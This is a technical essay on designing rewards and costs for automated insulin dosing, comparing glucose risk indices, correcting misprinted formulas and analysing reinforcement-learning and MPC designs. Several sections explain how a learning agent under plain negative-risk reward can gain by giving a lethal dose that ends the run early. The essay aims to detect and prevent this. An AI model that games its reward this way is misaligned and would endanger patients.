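The Kovatchev and Magni risk indices can rank the same two glucose records in opposite order. In one record, the patient spends half the time at 70 mg/dL and half at 180. In the other, the patient spends half the time at 139 and half at 250. Average Kovatchev risk is lower for the first record (7.7 versus 12.0), but average Magni risk is lower for the second (7.9 versus 12.7), even though the second patient is above the target range half the time and the first never leaves it.

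If an agent lets a patient's steady glucose drift up from 112.5 to 139 mg/dL, its reward per reading rises by 2.1 points when it is trained on Magni risk but falls by 1.6 points when it is trained on Kovatchev risk.

Real glucose is never steady, which pushes the best average even higher. Suppose glucose spends half its time 40 mg/dL above some center and half its time 40 below. Average risk is lowest when the center is about 130 mg/dL for the Kovatchev index and about 154 for the Magni index. Both centers are above the glucose level where the index is zero, because a fall of 40 from that level adds more risk than a rise of 40, so the agent can reduce its average risk by keeping glucose higher.

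In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this arithmetic. They ran a PID controller at different glucose targets on three virtual patients and scored it with Magni risk, where a total closer to zero is better. The total was −28,430 at a target of 120 mg/dL, −23,320 at 140, −18,100 at 160 and −25,220 at 180. The best of the targets they tried was 160, about 20 mg/dL above the level where Magni risk is zero. A doctor might reasonably question choosing this controller over the one aimed at 120.

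Fox and colleagues found that a reward based on Magni risk led to less hypoglycemia than rewards for time in range or closeness to a target level. Their agent had to infer meals from noisy readings, so it could easily give insulin for a rise that was already over. Leaving a margin above hypoglycemic levels makes sense for such an agent, but less sense for a controller that knows when meals are coming and can hold glucose closer to a target.

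Kovatchev risk may give too little of this protection. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* trained agents on nine rewards. Under the agent trained on Kovatchev risk, glucose was below 72 mg/dL 3.75% of the time, compared with 0 to 0.54% under agents whose rewards penalized lows much more heavily. In a second test, with larger mealtime doses, the figures were 1.57% and about 0.1%. But the index probably isn't the whole explanation. In the first test, an agent trained on another reward achieved the lowest Kovatchev risk, 4.61, so some of the difference must come from how well the algorithm learned from each reward. The experiment also used only one virtual patient, built on Hovorka's equations.

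*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) compared candidate rewards on daily glucose records and found that Magni risk was one of the two that correlated least with time in range and time below range. The weak correlation with time in range is expected from the table, because time in range counts 70 and 180 equally. The weak correlation with time below range is more of a problem, since preventing lows is the main argument for Magni risk. This may be partly because a day with no lows can still have a high Magni risk if the patient spends much of it at 300.

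Some researchers object to any index with a single best glucose level. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the clinical goal is a range, so a reward should be flat across part of it. Both risk indices are nearly flat around the glucose level where they equal zero, so the objection matters mainly toward the edges of the range. An agent trained on Kovatchev risk will still give insulin to bring a patient down from 170 to 112.5, and that insulin could later cause a low.

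### Misprints in the published formulas

Anyone who copies the Magni formula from a paper should test it before training on it. Fox and colleagues print it as

$$10\,\big(3.35506\,(\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)^2$$

where the multiplier applies only to the logarithm and not to the whole difference. The slip looks minor but ruins the formula. This version gives about 553 at 70 mg/dL and 798 at 139. It reaches zero near 3 mg/dL and climbs at every higher level, so an agent trained on it would earn the most by driving the patient's glucose down to a lethal level.

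Fox and colleagues almost certainly used the correct formula in their experiments. They report a median risk of 4.24 for their agent, which under the misprinted formula would require a glucose level of around 4 mg/dL or less. *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023), which uses simglucose to test a method for choosing doses, has the same misplaced bracket. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* correctly puts the multiplier outside the difference.

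The multiplier, 3.35506, is also doubtful. Fox and colleagues say that the constants give a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280, but this multiplier gives 22.3. Solving the 2007 conditions of Magni and colleagues reproduces the printed exponent, 0.8353, and offset, 3.7932, but gives a multiplier of about 3.55. Emerson and colleagues print 3.5506, which gives 25.0 at both levels. The extra 3 in 3.35506 is most likely a typing error.

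This error is much less serious than the bracket error. The larger multiplier raises every score by 12% but doesn't change the best glucose level or any rankings. It matters when the reward includes another term, such as a fixed penalty for dangerously low glucose, because it shifts the balance between the two terms. It also matters when comparing risk scores between papers, because the constant alone could produce a 12% difference.

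A risk index can also give wrong results if its constants don't match the glucose units. Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, where 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the Magni constants for mg/dL but describes glucose as being in mmol/L. Taken literally, that puts the lowest risk at 139 mmol/L, or about 2,500 mg/dL, so higher glucose scores better throughout the range a person could survive. The mistake may be only in the text. Kovatchev risk has separate constants for mmol/L, which *Diabetes Technology* lists as 1.794, 1.026 and 1.861.

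Published versions of Kovatchev's formula also contain errors. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) moves the multiplier outside the square without squaring it, which gives a factor of 15.09 instead of 22.77 and lowers every score by about a third. *Diabetes Technology* prints the LBGI and HBGI with an extra square, which would give a constant reading of 50 mg/dL an LBGI of about 506.

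Checking an implementation of the risk function takes a minute. A correct Kovatchev function returns nearly zero at 112.5 mg/dL and 100 at both 20 and 600. A correct Magni function returns nearly zero at 139 and the same value at 70 and 280, either 22.3 or 25.0 depending on the multiplier. If a paper reports these values along with the formula, readers don't have to work out which version it used.

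### Where the constants come from

Kovatchev's constants follow from the range of possible readings and a clinical target range. Magni's follow from a judgment about which high readings are as bad as which low ones. Neither set is derived from data on how often patients came to harm at a given glucose level. The inputs are sensible, but a different expert could choose others, which would change the glucose level that the index rates as best.

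Magni's own group changed the constants in its risk formula within a year. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2008) gives them as 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156. With these constants, 40 and 500 mg/dL both score 100, 90 and 180 both score 7.6, and the risk is zero near 126. The paper's target range is 90 to 180, so the group seems to have reapplied Kovatchev's method to a narrower target. The name "Magni risk" therefore doesn't identify a formula unless the constants are given too.

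*Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* shows the same dependence in patients whose glucose drops too low after weight-loss surgery. It recalculated Kovatchev's function for a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 mg/dL and a target range of 70 to 140 mg/dL. With the new constants, the function is zero at about 96 mg/dL. *Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control* describes an older formula, GRADE, whose risk is lowest at 90 mg/dL.

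One published formula gives a perfect score to a patient who stays at 126 mg/dL, while the others penalize that level as too high or too low. An experimenter who uses glucose risk as the true reward is adopting one of these judgments. Finished runs are worth rescoring with a second index, which requires no new simulation because the simulator has already recorded the glucose. If an agent's true reward falls when computed with Kovatchev risk but rises with Magni risk, the supposed reward hacking may only reflect the choice between 112.5 and 139 mg/dL as the better level.

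### What a single reading leaves out

Both indices ignore how fast glucose is changing. A patient at 80 mg/dL whose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute will reach 50 in 15 minutes if the fall continues at that rate. Kovatchev risk at 80 is only 4.0, so the score will indicate little danger until the patient is close to hypoglycemia.

*Diabetes Technology* treats the rate of change as a separate measurement, best taken over about 15 minutes, and uses its standard deviation to judge how stable a patient is. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead predicts glucose two hours ahead and rewards an action for lowering the predicted risk compared with doing nothing. This gives the agent credit sooner, but any error in the forecast becomes an error in the reward.

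A single reading also can't show whether the patient has been at 55 mg/dL for five minutes or three hours. Averaging helps only partly, because an average ignores order. Twelve five-minute readings of 50 mg/dL scattered through the day produce the same LBGI as one unbroken hour at 50. An experimenter who cares about long lows has to count episodes separately.

### The Glycemia Risk Index

The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) has a similar name but scores a whole glucose record, usually two weeks long. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how researchers collected 14-day CGM records from 225 adults on insulin and had 330 experienced clinicians rank them from best to worst. The researchers then derived the index's weights by fitting a formula that predicts the rankings from standard CGM measures.

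The formula needs only four percentages of time, as *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* sets out. Let $VL$ be the percentage below 54 mg/dL, $L$ the percentage from 54 to 69, $H$ from 181 to 250, and $VH$ above 250:

$$GRI = 3.0\,(VL + 0.8\,L) + 1.6\,(VH + 0.5\,H)$$

The Glycemia Risk Index has a maximum score of 100. Each percentage point of time adds 3.0 points below 54 mg/dL, 2.4 from 54 to 69, 0.8 from 181 to 250 and 1.6 above 250. *Exploring the Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Pediatric Diabetes* shows how clinicians can plot the low and high components on two axes, with diagonal lines that divide the chart into five zones from best to worst. Like the LBGI and HBGI, the chart makes frequent lows easier to notice when the total score is good.

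The GRI agrees with Magni risk in some comparisons and with Kovatchev risk in others. One hour a day at 60 mg/dL adds 10 points to the GRI, and one hour at 250 mg/dL adds 3.3. Magni risk also rates the low as worse, but Kovatchev risk rates the high as worse. For the two records compared earlier, the GRI is 0 for the patient who alternates between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 40 for the one who alternates between 139 and 250 mg/dL. Kovatchev risk also ranks the second patient as worse off, while Magni risk gives the opposite ranking.

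The clinicians' rankings are a better basis for weighting lows against highs than one group's choice of constants. But they are still opinions about glucose records, and *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* says that researchers have yet to establish how well the GRI predicts long-term complications. The review also notes that the GRI doesn't distinguish day from night.

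The GRI also suits some patients better than others. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* examined 147 children in Saudi Arabia who had few lows. Their GRI closely tracked time in range (a correlation of −0.941), so it added little to the simpler measure. Children who spent more time below 70 mg/dL tended to have slightly lower (better) GRI scores (a correlation of −0.244), presumably because they spent less time with high glucose.

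The GRI's main drawbacks for a learning agent are its steps and its ceiling. Readings of 53 and 20 mg/dL receive the same penalty, so the agent would gain nothing by bringing a patient partway back from a severe low. Any policy that keeps the patient below 54 mg/dL for more than a third of the time scores the maximum of 100, however much worse it gets. The GRI is more useful for comparing finished policies that are already reasonably safe, as a second measure alongside whichever risk index the experiment uses.

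## Turning a risk index into a training reward

A risk index scores a single glucose reading, but an agent needs a reward at every step of a run that lasts for days. The designer has to decide how to compute the reward from the score and what the agent receives if the run stops early. These decisions matter as much as the choice of index. Under one reward based on Magni risk, an agent can earn more by killing a simulated patient whose glucose is hard to control, while another reward based on the same index does not create this incentive.

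### Negative risk and the early exit

Fox and colleagues set the reward at each step to the negative of the Magni risk of the current glucose reading. This reward is zero at 139 mg/dL and negative everywhere else, so extra steps can never raise the agent's total. Their simulator ends the run, and with it the rewards, when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL. The agent can therefore score higher by giving a lethal dose that ends the run early.

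Suppose glucose starts at 139 mg/dL and falls by 10 at each five-minute step, about as fast as in the last stage of the stuck-pump simulation. It drops below 10 at the thirteenth step. The penalties grow from 0.3 at the first reading to 391 at the last, and with a discount factor of 0.99 they add up to about 840. If the patient instead lives on at a constant risk $\rho$, the penalties add up to

$$\rho + 0.99\rho + 0.99^2\rho + \dots = \frac{\rho}{1-0.99} = 100\rho$$

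The agent therefore earns more reward by killing the patient whenever the average risk would otherwise stay above 8.4. The standard controllers in the same paper had median risks between 8.3 and 8.9, and a learning agent needs a lot of training to match them.

Fox and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting 100,000 from the reward when a run ends at a dangerous level. This is more than the penalty for even the worst run that continues. The highest Magni risk inside the permitted range is 359, at 10 mg/dL (the risk at 1,000 mg/dL is only 171). Holding a patient at 10 mg/dL forever would give a total discounted penalty of about 36,000, so ending the run is always worse than continuing. In general, the termination penalty should exceed the largest possible risk divided by $1-\gamma$.

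To ensure that an agent never gains by ending an episode early, the termination penalty must exceed the largest total discounted risk the agent could accumulate by continuing. That total depends on the discount factor. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* subtracts 15,000 when glucose is at or below 39 mg/dL. Kovatchev risk reaches 100 at 600 mg/dL, so the largest total is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the penalty is large enough. The penalty is too small at 0.995, where the total is 20,000, and at 0.997, where it is about 33,000.

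On a subset of six patients, the termination penalty cut the share of test runs with a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%. If every agent had learned to end its runs, the rate without the penalty would have been close to 100%. A well-trained agent has less to gain from ending a run because its average risk is below 8.4. Choosing among saved policies probably also removed some of the worst ones. The remaining failures may be ordinary dosing mistakes, which a penalty can discourage but not rule out.

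Fox and colleagues used a different fix when they fine-tuned a network that they had already trained on another patient. They dropped the termination penalty and added 100 to every reward. This looks unrelated, but over a run of $T$ steps the added rewards come to

$$100\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = 10{,}000 - \gamma^T \cdot 10{,}000$$

The first term is the same for every run. The second is a penalty of 10,000 when the run ends. Adding 100 per step is therefore equivalent to a termination penalty a tenth the size of the original. It makes continuing worthwhile as long as average risk stays below 100, which is the Magni risk at a glucose level of about 33 or 620 mg/dL.

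Fox and colleagues found that returns varied less during training with the smaller correction than with the huge penalty, which made the updates to the network more consistent. They considered the huge penalty's extra protection unnecessary because their starting policies were already stable. The huge penalty is the safer choice when training starts from an untrained network, which lacks that stability.

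### What the 2020 agents achieved

In the main result of Fox and colleagues, median risk across 30 virtual patients fell from 8.34 with a policy that imitates careful dosing by hand to 4.24 with a learned agent that worked alongside automatic mealtime doses. Both had meal information. Without meal information, the learned agent's median risk was 6.50, compared with 8.86 for a PID controller that they had tuned to minimize the same score.

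Most of the improvement came from preventing lows. With mealtime doses, time in range was nearly the same under a PID controller (76.5%) and the agent (77.1%). But median time below 70 mg/dL was 3.2% under the PID controller and 0.0% under the agent, while time above 180 was 18.7% and 22.4%. Training on Magni risk should produce this trade, though a patient worried about eye damage might not want the extra time at high glucose.

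The paper's abstract also reports that total time below range fell from 4,610 days to 6. This seems inconsistent with the paper's results table, in which a quarter of the agent's runs spent at least 0.9% of the time below range. Those runs alone would add up to about 200 days below range out of the 90,000 test days, so the medians are safer to quote.

Nothing in this reward limits insulin use. Fox and colleagues warned that an agent might therefore use too much, and suggested that later rewards account for resource use.

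### Rewarding the change in risk

Simglucose's default reward, the drop in risk from one step to the next, uses the same kind of index differently. If $\rho_t$ is the risk at step $t$, nearly everything cancels without discounting:

$$(\rho_0 - \rho_1) + (\rho_1 - \rho_2) + \dots + (\rho_{T-1} - \rho_T) = \rho_0 - \rho_T$$

The undiscounted total of simglucose's default reward depends only on the first and last glucose readings. A patient who starts at 112.5 mg/dL, spends three hours at 50 and returns to 112.5 produces a total of zero, the same as a patient who never leaves 112.5. The agent loses 22.5 points of reward as Kovatchev risk rises on the way down, then regains them on the way up. The total is therefore useless as a score for a finished run, although it is easy to report by accident.

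Discounting prevents the cancellation, because the recovery comes later than the fall and counts for less. At a discount of 0.99, the three-hour low costs about 6.8 points. Collecting the terms for each reading gives the general result:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t) = \rho_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t - \gamma^{T-1}\rho_T$$

In a run that never ends, the last term vanishes, leaving a constant minus $1-\gamma$ times the discounted sum of risks. The default reward then ranks policies exactly as negative risk does, but makes every difference between policies 100 times smaller.

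The two rewards differ when a run ends. Under the difference reward, stopping at risk $\rho_T$ has the same value as staying at that risk forever, because the remaining terms of an endless run at that level would also add up to $\gamma^{T-1}\rho_T$. The reward therefore includes a termination penalty that depends on the risk at which the run stops. If the floor is 10 mg/dL, the Kovatchev risk there is 193, so ending the run is very bad for the agent. Simglucose's original floor was 70 mg/dL, where the risk is only about 8. A patient who swings between 139 and 250 mg/dL has an average risk of 12, so the agent would do better to end the run by pushing that patient just below 70.

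A time limit creates a similar problem. Xie's example training script uses a discount of 0.99 and caps each run at 100 steps. If the learning program treats the cap as a real ending, the last reading accounts for 37% of the total weight on risk, and the 99 earlier readings make up the rest.

The next table gives the discounted return for three futures that begin at 139 mg/dL. In the first, glucose stays at 139. In the second, it rises to 250 at the next reading and stays there. The third is the fatal fall described above. The first four rewards in the table use Magni risk, and the last is 1 for each reading in range and 0 otherwise.

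| Reward, at a discount of 0.99 | Stays at 139 | Stays at 250 | Fatal fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative risk | 0 | −1,570 | −840 |
| Negative risk, −100,000 at the end | 0 | −1,570 | −89,500 |
| Negative risk, +100 per step | 10,000 | 8,430 | 380 |
| Change in risk | 0 | −16 | −351 |
| Time in range | 100 | 0 | 6 |

The fatal fall scores higher than a lifetime at 250 mg/dL under plain negative risk, but it scores lowest under the three corrected versions. It also scores higher on time in range, because the falling patient has six in-range readings on the way down and the patient at 250 mg/dL has none.

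### Time in range, targets and zones

The time-in-range reward is the easiest to defend to a doctor, because maximizing its average maximizes a standard clinical measure. Its weakness as a training signal is that it's flat both inside and outside the range. Readings of 181 and 400 both earn zero, so an agent lowering a patient's glucose from 400 gets no credit until the reading reaches 180. Inside the range, a reading of 71 earns as much as 120, so the agent has little reason to keep a safety margin above 70.

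*Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, the nine-reward study from Tromsø, tested these effects by changing only the reward. Its virtual patient ate four meals a day, with random shifts in their size and timing, and miscounted the carbohydrates by up to 30%. A formula set the mealtime doses and the agent controlled the rest of the insulin, so the agent could respond to low blood glucose only by switching the pump off. Each test covered 100 runs of 36 hours. The researchers ran the tests once with one unit of insulin for every 30 grams of carbohydrate and again with one unit for every 25 grams, which gives larger mealtime doses.

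Several of the nine rewards use a target of 108 mg/dL. The squared reward is the negative squared distance from the target, and the tight binary reward is 1 when the glucose reading is within 10 mg/dL of it. The Hovorka reward is $-(b_t - y_t)^2$, where $b_t$ is the reading and $y_t$ is a desired path back to the target. The path falls linearly from a high and rises exponentially from a low, so the agent isn't penalized for not correcting a high immediately.

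The asymmetric reward is hand-built. It peaks at 1 when glucose is 108 mg/dL, falls to 0 at 72 and at 180, and stays at 0 above that. Below 72 it drops steeply, reaching −100 at 54. One reading below 54 therefore cancels 100 readings at 108. A tight version starts the steep drop at 90.

| Training reward | In range, 30 g per unit (%) | Below 72 mg/dL (%) | In range, 25 g per unit (%) | Below 72 mg/dL (%) |
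|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed dosing rule) | 83.45 | 2.42 | 79.22 | 14.65 |
| Time in range | 86.92 | 6.68 | 91.99 | 4.86 |
| Tight binary | 85.03 | 0.55 | 90.48 | 1.78 |
| Squared | 89.81 | 4.13 | 92.82 | 2.54 |
| Kovatchev risk | 86.60 | 3.75 | 91.52 | 1.57 |
| Hovorka | 88.95 | 0.00 | 90.97 | 0.09 |
| Asymmetric | 88.10 | 0.54 | 87.81 | 0.08 |
| Tight asymmetric | 83.57 | 0.00 | 86.90 | 0.15 |

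In both tests, the agent trained on the squared reward achieved more time in range than the agent trained on time in range itself, presumably because the squared reward gives the agent a direction to move in at every reading. Training on time in range also produced the most lows of any reward in the table. Narrowing the rewarded range to 98–118 removed most of those lows but increased time above 180.

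The Hovorka reward looks like the best compromise here, with almost no lows and about 90% of time in range, even though it has no explicit extra penalty for low glucose. The tight asymmetric reward also prevented lows, but in the first test the patient spent 16.4% of the time above 180 mg/dL, more than under the fixed dosing rule.

The paper's formula for the absolute-distance reward is misprinted without its minus sign. As printed, it would reward the agent for moving away from the target. The results show that the code must have used the correct sign.

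These rankings come from one virtual patient, and the reported spread measures variation across test runs, not across repeated training runs. Retraining with the same rewards might reorder the close results. The large differences in time spent with low blood glucose are more convincing because they appear at both mealtime doses.

*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* compared rewards without training an agent on each. It used an average of 284 days of data from each of 100 users of a commercial closed-loop system. The researchers summed each candidate reward for each patient and day, then checked how closely the totals correlated with clinical measures such as time in range. Magni risk and a triangle-shaped reward had the weakest correlations.

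This method takes little effort and uses data from real patients, but it can't show whether an agent will learn well from a reward. The time-in-range reward, summed over a day, matches time in range perfectly by definition. Yet when the researchers trained agents on it, some couldn't bring glucose down after meals, which the researchers attributed to the reward's lack of information at high glucose levels. The data also come from days managed by an existing controller, and a new agent may produce days unlike any of them.

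The same study shows that how well a reward works can depend on safeguards outside it. A standard calculator set the mealtime doses, and a separate rule stopped all insulin when it predicted low blood sugar. An agent with that protection depends less on its reward to avoid lows than the agents of Fox and colleagues did. A reward that works well with the cutoff may be unsafe in a system without it.

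### Charging for insulin

Some rewards also penalize each dose. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* gives a reward of 10 for a reading between 100 and 150 mg/dL. It subtracts 1 outside that range unless glucose is already moving back, and 100 if the run ends below 70 or above 200. It also subtracts $0.1a^2$ for a dose of $a$ units. The researchers wanted to discourage overdosing and gave insulin resistance, in which the body stops responding to small doses, as a reason to use as little insulin as possible.

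Squaring the dose makes the penalty smaller when the same amount of insulin is split into several doses. One dose of 5 units incurs a penalty of 2.5, while five doses of 1 unit incur 0.5 in total. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by spreading insulin out, which is a poor way to cover a meal that raises glucose quickly.

The agents' behavior was consistent with this. They treated one virtual adult, with the sensor noise removed, and could choose whole-unit doses from 0 to 5. An agent that saw only the current glucose gave 1 unit at every step. An agent that also saw an estimate of the insulin still active gave either 1 unit or nothing, and never ended a run with a low. A third agent, with a memory of past doses, used the whole range and often overdosed after meals. All three had the same reward, so the penalty can't be the only cause of the small doses. The researchers suggest that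 doses above 1 unit may have been too strong for this patient.

The penalties in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* are much smaller, at 0.005 per unit of bolus insulin plus 0.005 for giving a bolus at all, so a 6-unit bolus lowers the reward by 0.035. The agent also receives a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 when glucose is in range and it recommends no bolus, meal or exercise. Giving the bolus forfeits that bonus, which is several times larger than the explicit penalty. A separate penalty for doing nothing when glucose is clearly high offsets some of the incentive to withhold boluses.

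Both rewards show why a designer should convert the weights into clinical terms, such as how many extra minutes above 180 mg/dL offset one saved unit of insulin. "A small insulin penalty" could mean one minute or one hour.

### GUIDE and rewards with many terms

*GUIDE* recommends a bolus, a snack or no action once an hour. Its glucose term adds up scores for the 12 readings that a model predicts for the next hour. For a reading $g$, the score is

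$$\begin{cases}-7\,(70-g) & g<70\\[2pt] 100\left(1-\dfrac{2\,|g-125|}{110}\right) & 70\le g\le 180\\[2pt] -2\,(g-180) & g>180\end{cases}$$

GUIDE gives a reading of 125 mg/dL a score of 100, and the score falls to zero at 70 and 180. The penalty for each mg/dL below 70 is three and a half times the penalty for each mg/dL above 180. A reading of 60 still gets a smaller penalty than a reading of 250 (70 versus 140), because 250 is much further outside the range. A reading of 50 also gets a penalty of 140, so GUIDE treats 50 and 250 as equally bad, as Kovatchev risk does.

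Each of the other five terms consists of rules with an upper and lower limit, which the designers included partly to stop the agent from exploiting the reward. For instance, one rule might penalize eating again too soon after a meal. The designers intended the glucose term to dominate, but whether it does depends on how tightly the limits constrain the other terms. A perfect hour of glucose earns 1,200, while the coefficient for repeated actions is 1,000 and those for insulin rules go up to 2,000.

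The researchers tested GUIDE on models of 25 adults, each fitted to that person's records. The best of five learning methods kept glucose in range 85.5% of the time on average, compared with 77.4% in the adults' real records. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a simulation that assumes the person follows every recommendation. The simulated glucose was also suspiciously steady. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about 15% under the best method, compared with 29% in the real records. Even random recommendations gave 21%, so the models probably leave out much of what makes real glucose hard to control.

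All five learning methods used the same reward, yet their average time in range varied from 69.4% to 85.5%. GUIDE's comparison with earlier work shows a similar spread, from 56% to 77%, among five controllers that used Magni risk. Their tasks also differed, but these results make it hard to credit an outcome to the reward alone. Measuring what GUIDE's extra terms contribute would require removing them one at a time and retraining.

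### Checks before training

The easiest way to check a reward is to write down a few glucose records by hand and compute their discounted returns, as in the table of three futures. This requires no simulator and can be done before any learning starts. The set should include a steady good level, a long high, a brief low with full recovery, and a fatal fall that ends the run. If no doctor would accept the resulting order, the reward is wrong. For a reward with several terms, the set should also include two records that differ only in insulin, to see how much extra time above 180 the agent would accept to save one unit.

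The choice of glucose value also matters. Fox and colleagues define their reward on the sensor reading, which can't go below 40 or above 400 mg/dL. Taken literally, this gives a patient at 15 the same score as one at 40. Without the termination penalty, the fatal fall would then reduce the total reward by about 410 instead of 840, and ending the run would score better than even a fairly good controller with an average risk of 5. Computing the reward from the simulator's exact glucose avoids this.

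An experimenter who already has runs from other policies can also check whether the new reward ranks those runs sensibly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) measured this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two rewards rank the same set of runs. The coefficient is 1 if the rewards agree on every pair of runs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The paper used 500 runs saved while training a policy on the reward that it treated as correct.

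Rewards that a language model wrote for the glucose task agreed only weakly with Pan and colleagues' health-risk reward. The correlation coefficient was 0.16 when the model was given just the task and the available measurements, 0.27 when it was also given a realistic description of the goals, and 0.21 when that description was very detailed. At 0.27, the two rewards agree on about 64% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The results also varied widely over three attempts.

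Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose an alternative that did much better. Language models choose a few quantities to measure. A model then compares pairs of imagined runs described by those quantities, and an algorithm fits weights to its choices. This gave a coefficient of 0.85 with the realistic description. Judging which of two outcomes is better seems easier than writing down the right weights, at least for the model they used.

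A high coefficient describes only the runs in the sample. The researchers did not train agents on the new rewards, and an agent might find a way to score well that does not appear in any of the 500 runs. It helps to add runs from deliberately bad policies, including one that overdoses insulin and one that gives none.

The last check is a short training run on one or two virtual patients, repeated with different random seeds. The experimenter should record how often episodes end early, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL, and total insulin, all separately from the reward. If the reward rises while episodes get shorter, the agent has probably learned to increase its reward by ending them early, and the termination rule needs fixing before the full experiment.

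## Writing the cost function of a model-predictive controller

Model-predictive control (MPC) also depends on a written score, usually called a cost because the controller minimizes it. Unlike a learning agent, an MPC controller needs no training, because it calculates each dose from a simple model of the patient. Engineers have added terms and limits to these costs, usually to prevent a particular kind of bad dose.

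### From a forecast to a dose

The controller first estimates the patient's current state from recent sensor readings. It then forecasts glucose under different series of future doses, searches for the series with the lowest cost, and gives only the first dose in that series. It repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives.

A standard cost has one term for glucose and one for insulin:

$$J = Q\sum_{k=1}^{P}(G_k - G_{target})^2 + R\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}u_k^2$$

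$G_k$ is the forecast glucose $k$ steps ahead, and $u_k$ is the planned dose minus the patient's basal dose. The forecast covers $P$ steps (the prediction horizon), and the plan covers $N$ steps (the control horizon). Only the ratio of the weights $Q$ and $R$ affects the dose, so $Q$ can be set to 1.

The smallest possible example has one dose and one forecast. Suppose glucose will be 200 mg/dL on basal insulin alone, the target is 110, and the model predicts that each extra unit lowers glucose by 40. The cost is then

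$$J = (200 - 40u - 110)^2 + Ru^2$$

and it is lowest at $u = 3600/(1600+R)$. The last column of the table gives the result if the model is wrong and each unit really lowers glucose by 60.

| Insulin weight $R$ | Extra insulin (units) | Forecast glucose (mg/dL) | Glucose if a unit lowers it by 60 (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 110 | 65 |
| 400 | 1.80 | 128 | 92 |
| 1,600 | 1.13 | 155 | 133 |

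### Why the cost includes insulin

The insulin term makes the controller more cautious. Without it, the patient in the table becomes hypoglycemic if the model underestimates the effect of insulin. A weight of 400 prevents this, but when the model is correct, the patient's glucose is 128 instead of 110.

The penalty on insulin doses in the controller's cost function is not meant to save money. Raising its weight from 0 to 400 saves 0.45 units of insulin, or about 14 cents at the price Pan and colleagues used. The penalty also applies to doses below the basal rate, whereas a charge for insulin would reward those doses.

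Many controllers penalize extra insulin far more than withheld insulin. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) uses a weight of 6,500 for insulin above the basal rate and 100 for insulin below it. Giving 0.1 units more than the basal amount in one five-minute step therefore adds 65 to the cost, about as much as a glucose forecast 8 mg/dL below the target zone at one step. Giving 0.1 units less adds 1. The imbalance makes sense because the controller can make up for a withheld dose five minutes later but can't take back an extra one.

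Engineers can also build the caution into the model. *Daily periodic target-zone modulation in the model predictive control problem*, a patent by Doyle, Dassau and Gondhalekar (2019), estimates the effect of one unit of insulin by dividing 1,800 by the number of units the patient uses in a day. For a patient on 45 units a day, the estimate is 40 mg/dL per unit. The model then multiplies this by a safety factor of 1.5, deliberately overstating the strength of insulin. In the example above, that alone would cut the dose from 2.25 to 1.5 units. The inventors had previously adjusted the safety factor, but they fixed it at 1.5 because changing the ratio of $Q$ to $R$ worked better. They also lowered the usual insulin weight from 50 to 15, which allows larger corrections.

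The insulin term also limits overdosing caused by a short prediction horizon. Doyle and colleagues cut the horizon from 100 steps, more than eight hours, to 9 steps, or 45 minutes, because the forecasts were poor beyond that. But rapid-acting insulin takes one to two hours to peak, so much of a dose's effect comes too late to count in the cost. Suppose only 10 of the 40 mg/dL drop per unit appear within the horizon. The best dose becomes $900/(100+R)$. Without an insulin term ($R=0$), that is 9 units, which would eventually lower glucose by 360 mg/dL and very likely kill the patient. With $R=1{,}600$, it is 0.53 units.

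### Targets, paths and zones

A fixed target makes any high reading expensive until it is gone, which encourages the controller to correct too fast. Roman Hovorka's group replaced the fixed target with a moving one in *Nonlinear model predictive control of glucose concentration* (2004), a controller for fasting periods such as the night. Chassin (2005), in *In silico testing of glucose controllers*, gives the details. The final target is 108 mg/dL, and from a high the path toward it falls in a straight line by at most 36 mg/dL an hour. A patient at 216 mg/dL therefore has three hours to reach the target, and a forecast of 180 after one hour costs nothing. The path up from a low is faster. (The Hovorka reward in *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* borrows this path.)

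The second part of Hovorka's cost function penalizes variation in the planned infusion rates, favoring steady delivery. The controller also re-estimates the patient's parameters from recent readings, and separate safety rules override the infusion rate it calculates, even when that rate has the lowest cost. For example, the pump drops to 0.1 units an hour when glucose is falling too fast or is below a threshold. If the fitted model implies an implausibly high need for insulin, the controller returns to a basal rate based on the patient's usual daily total.

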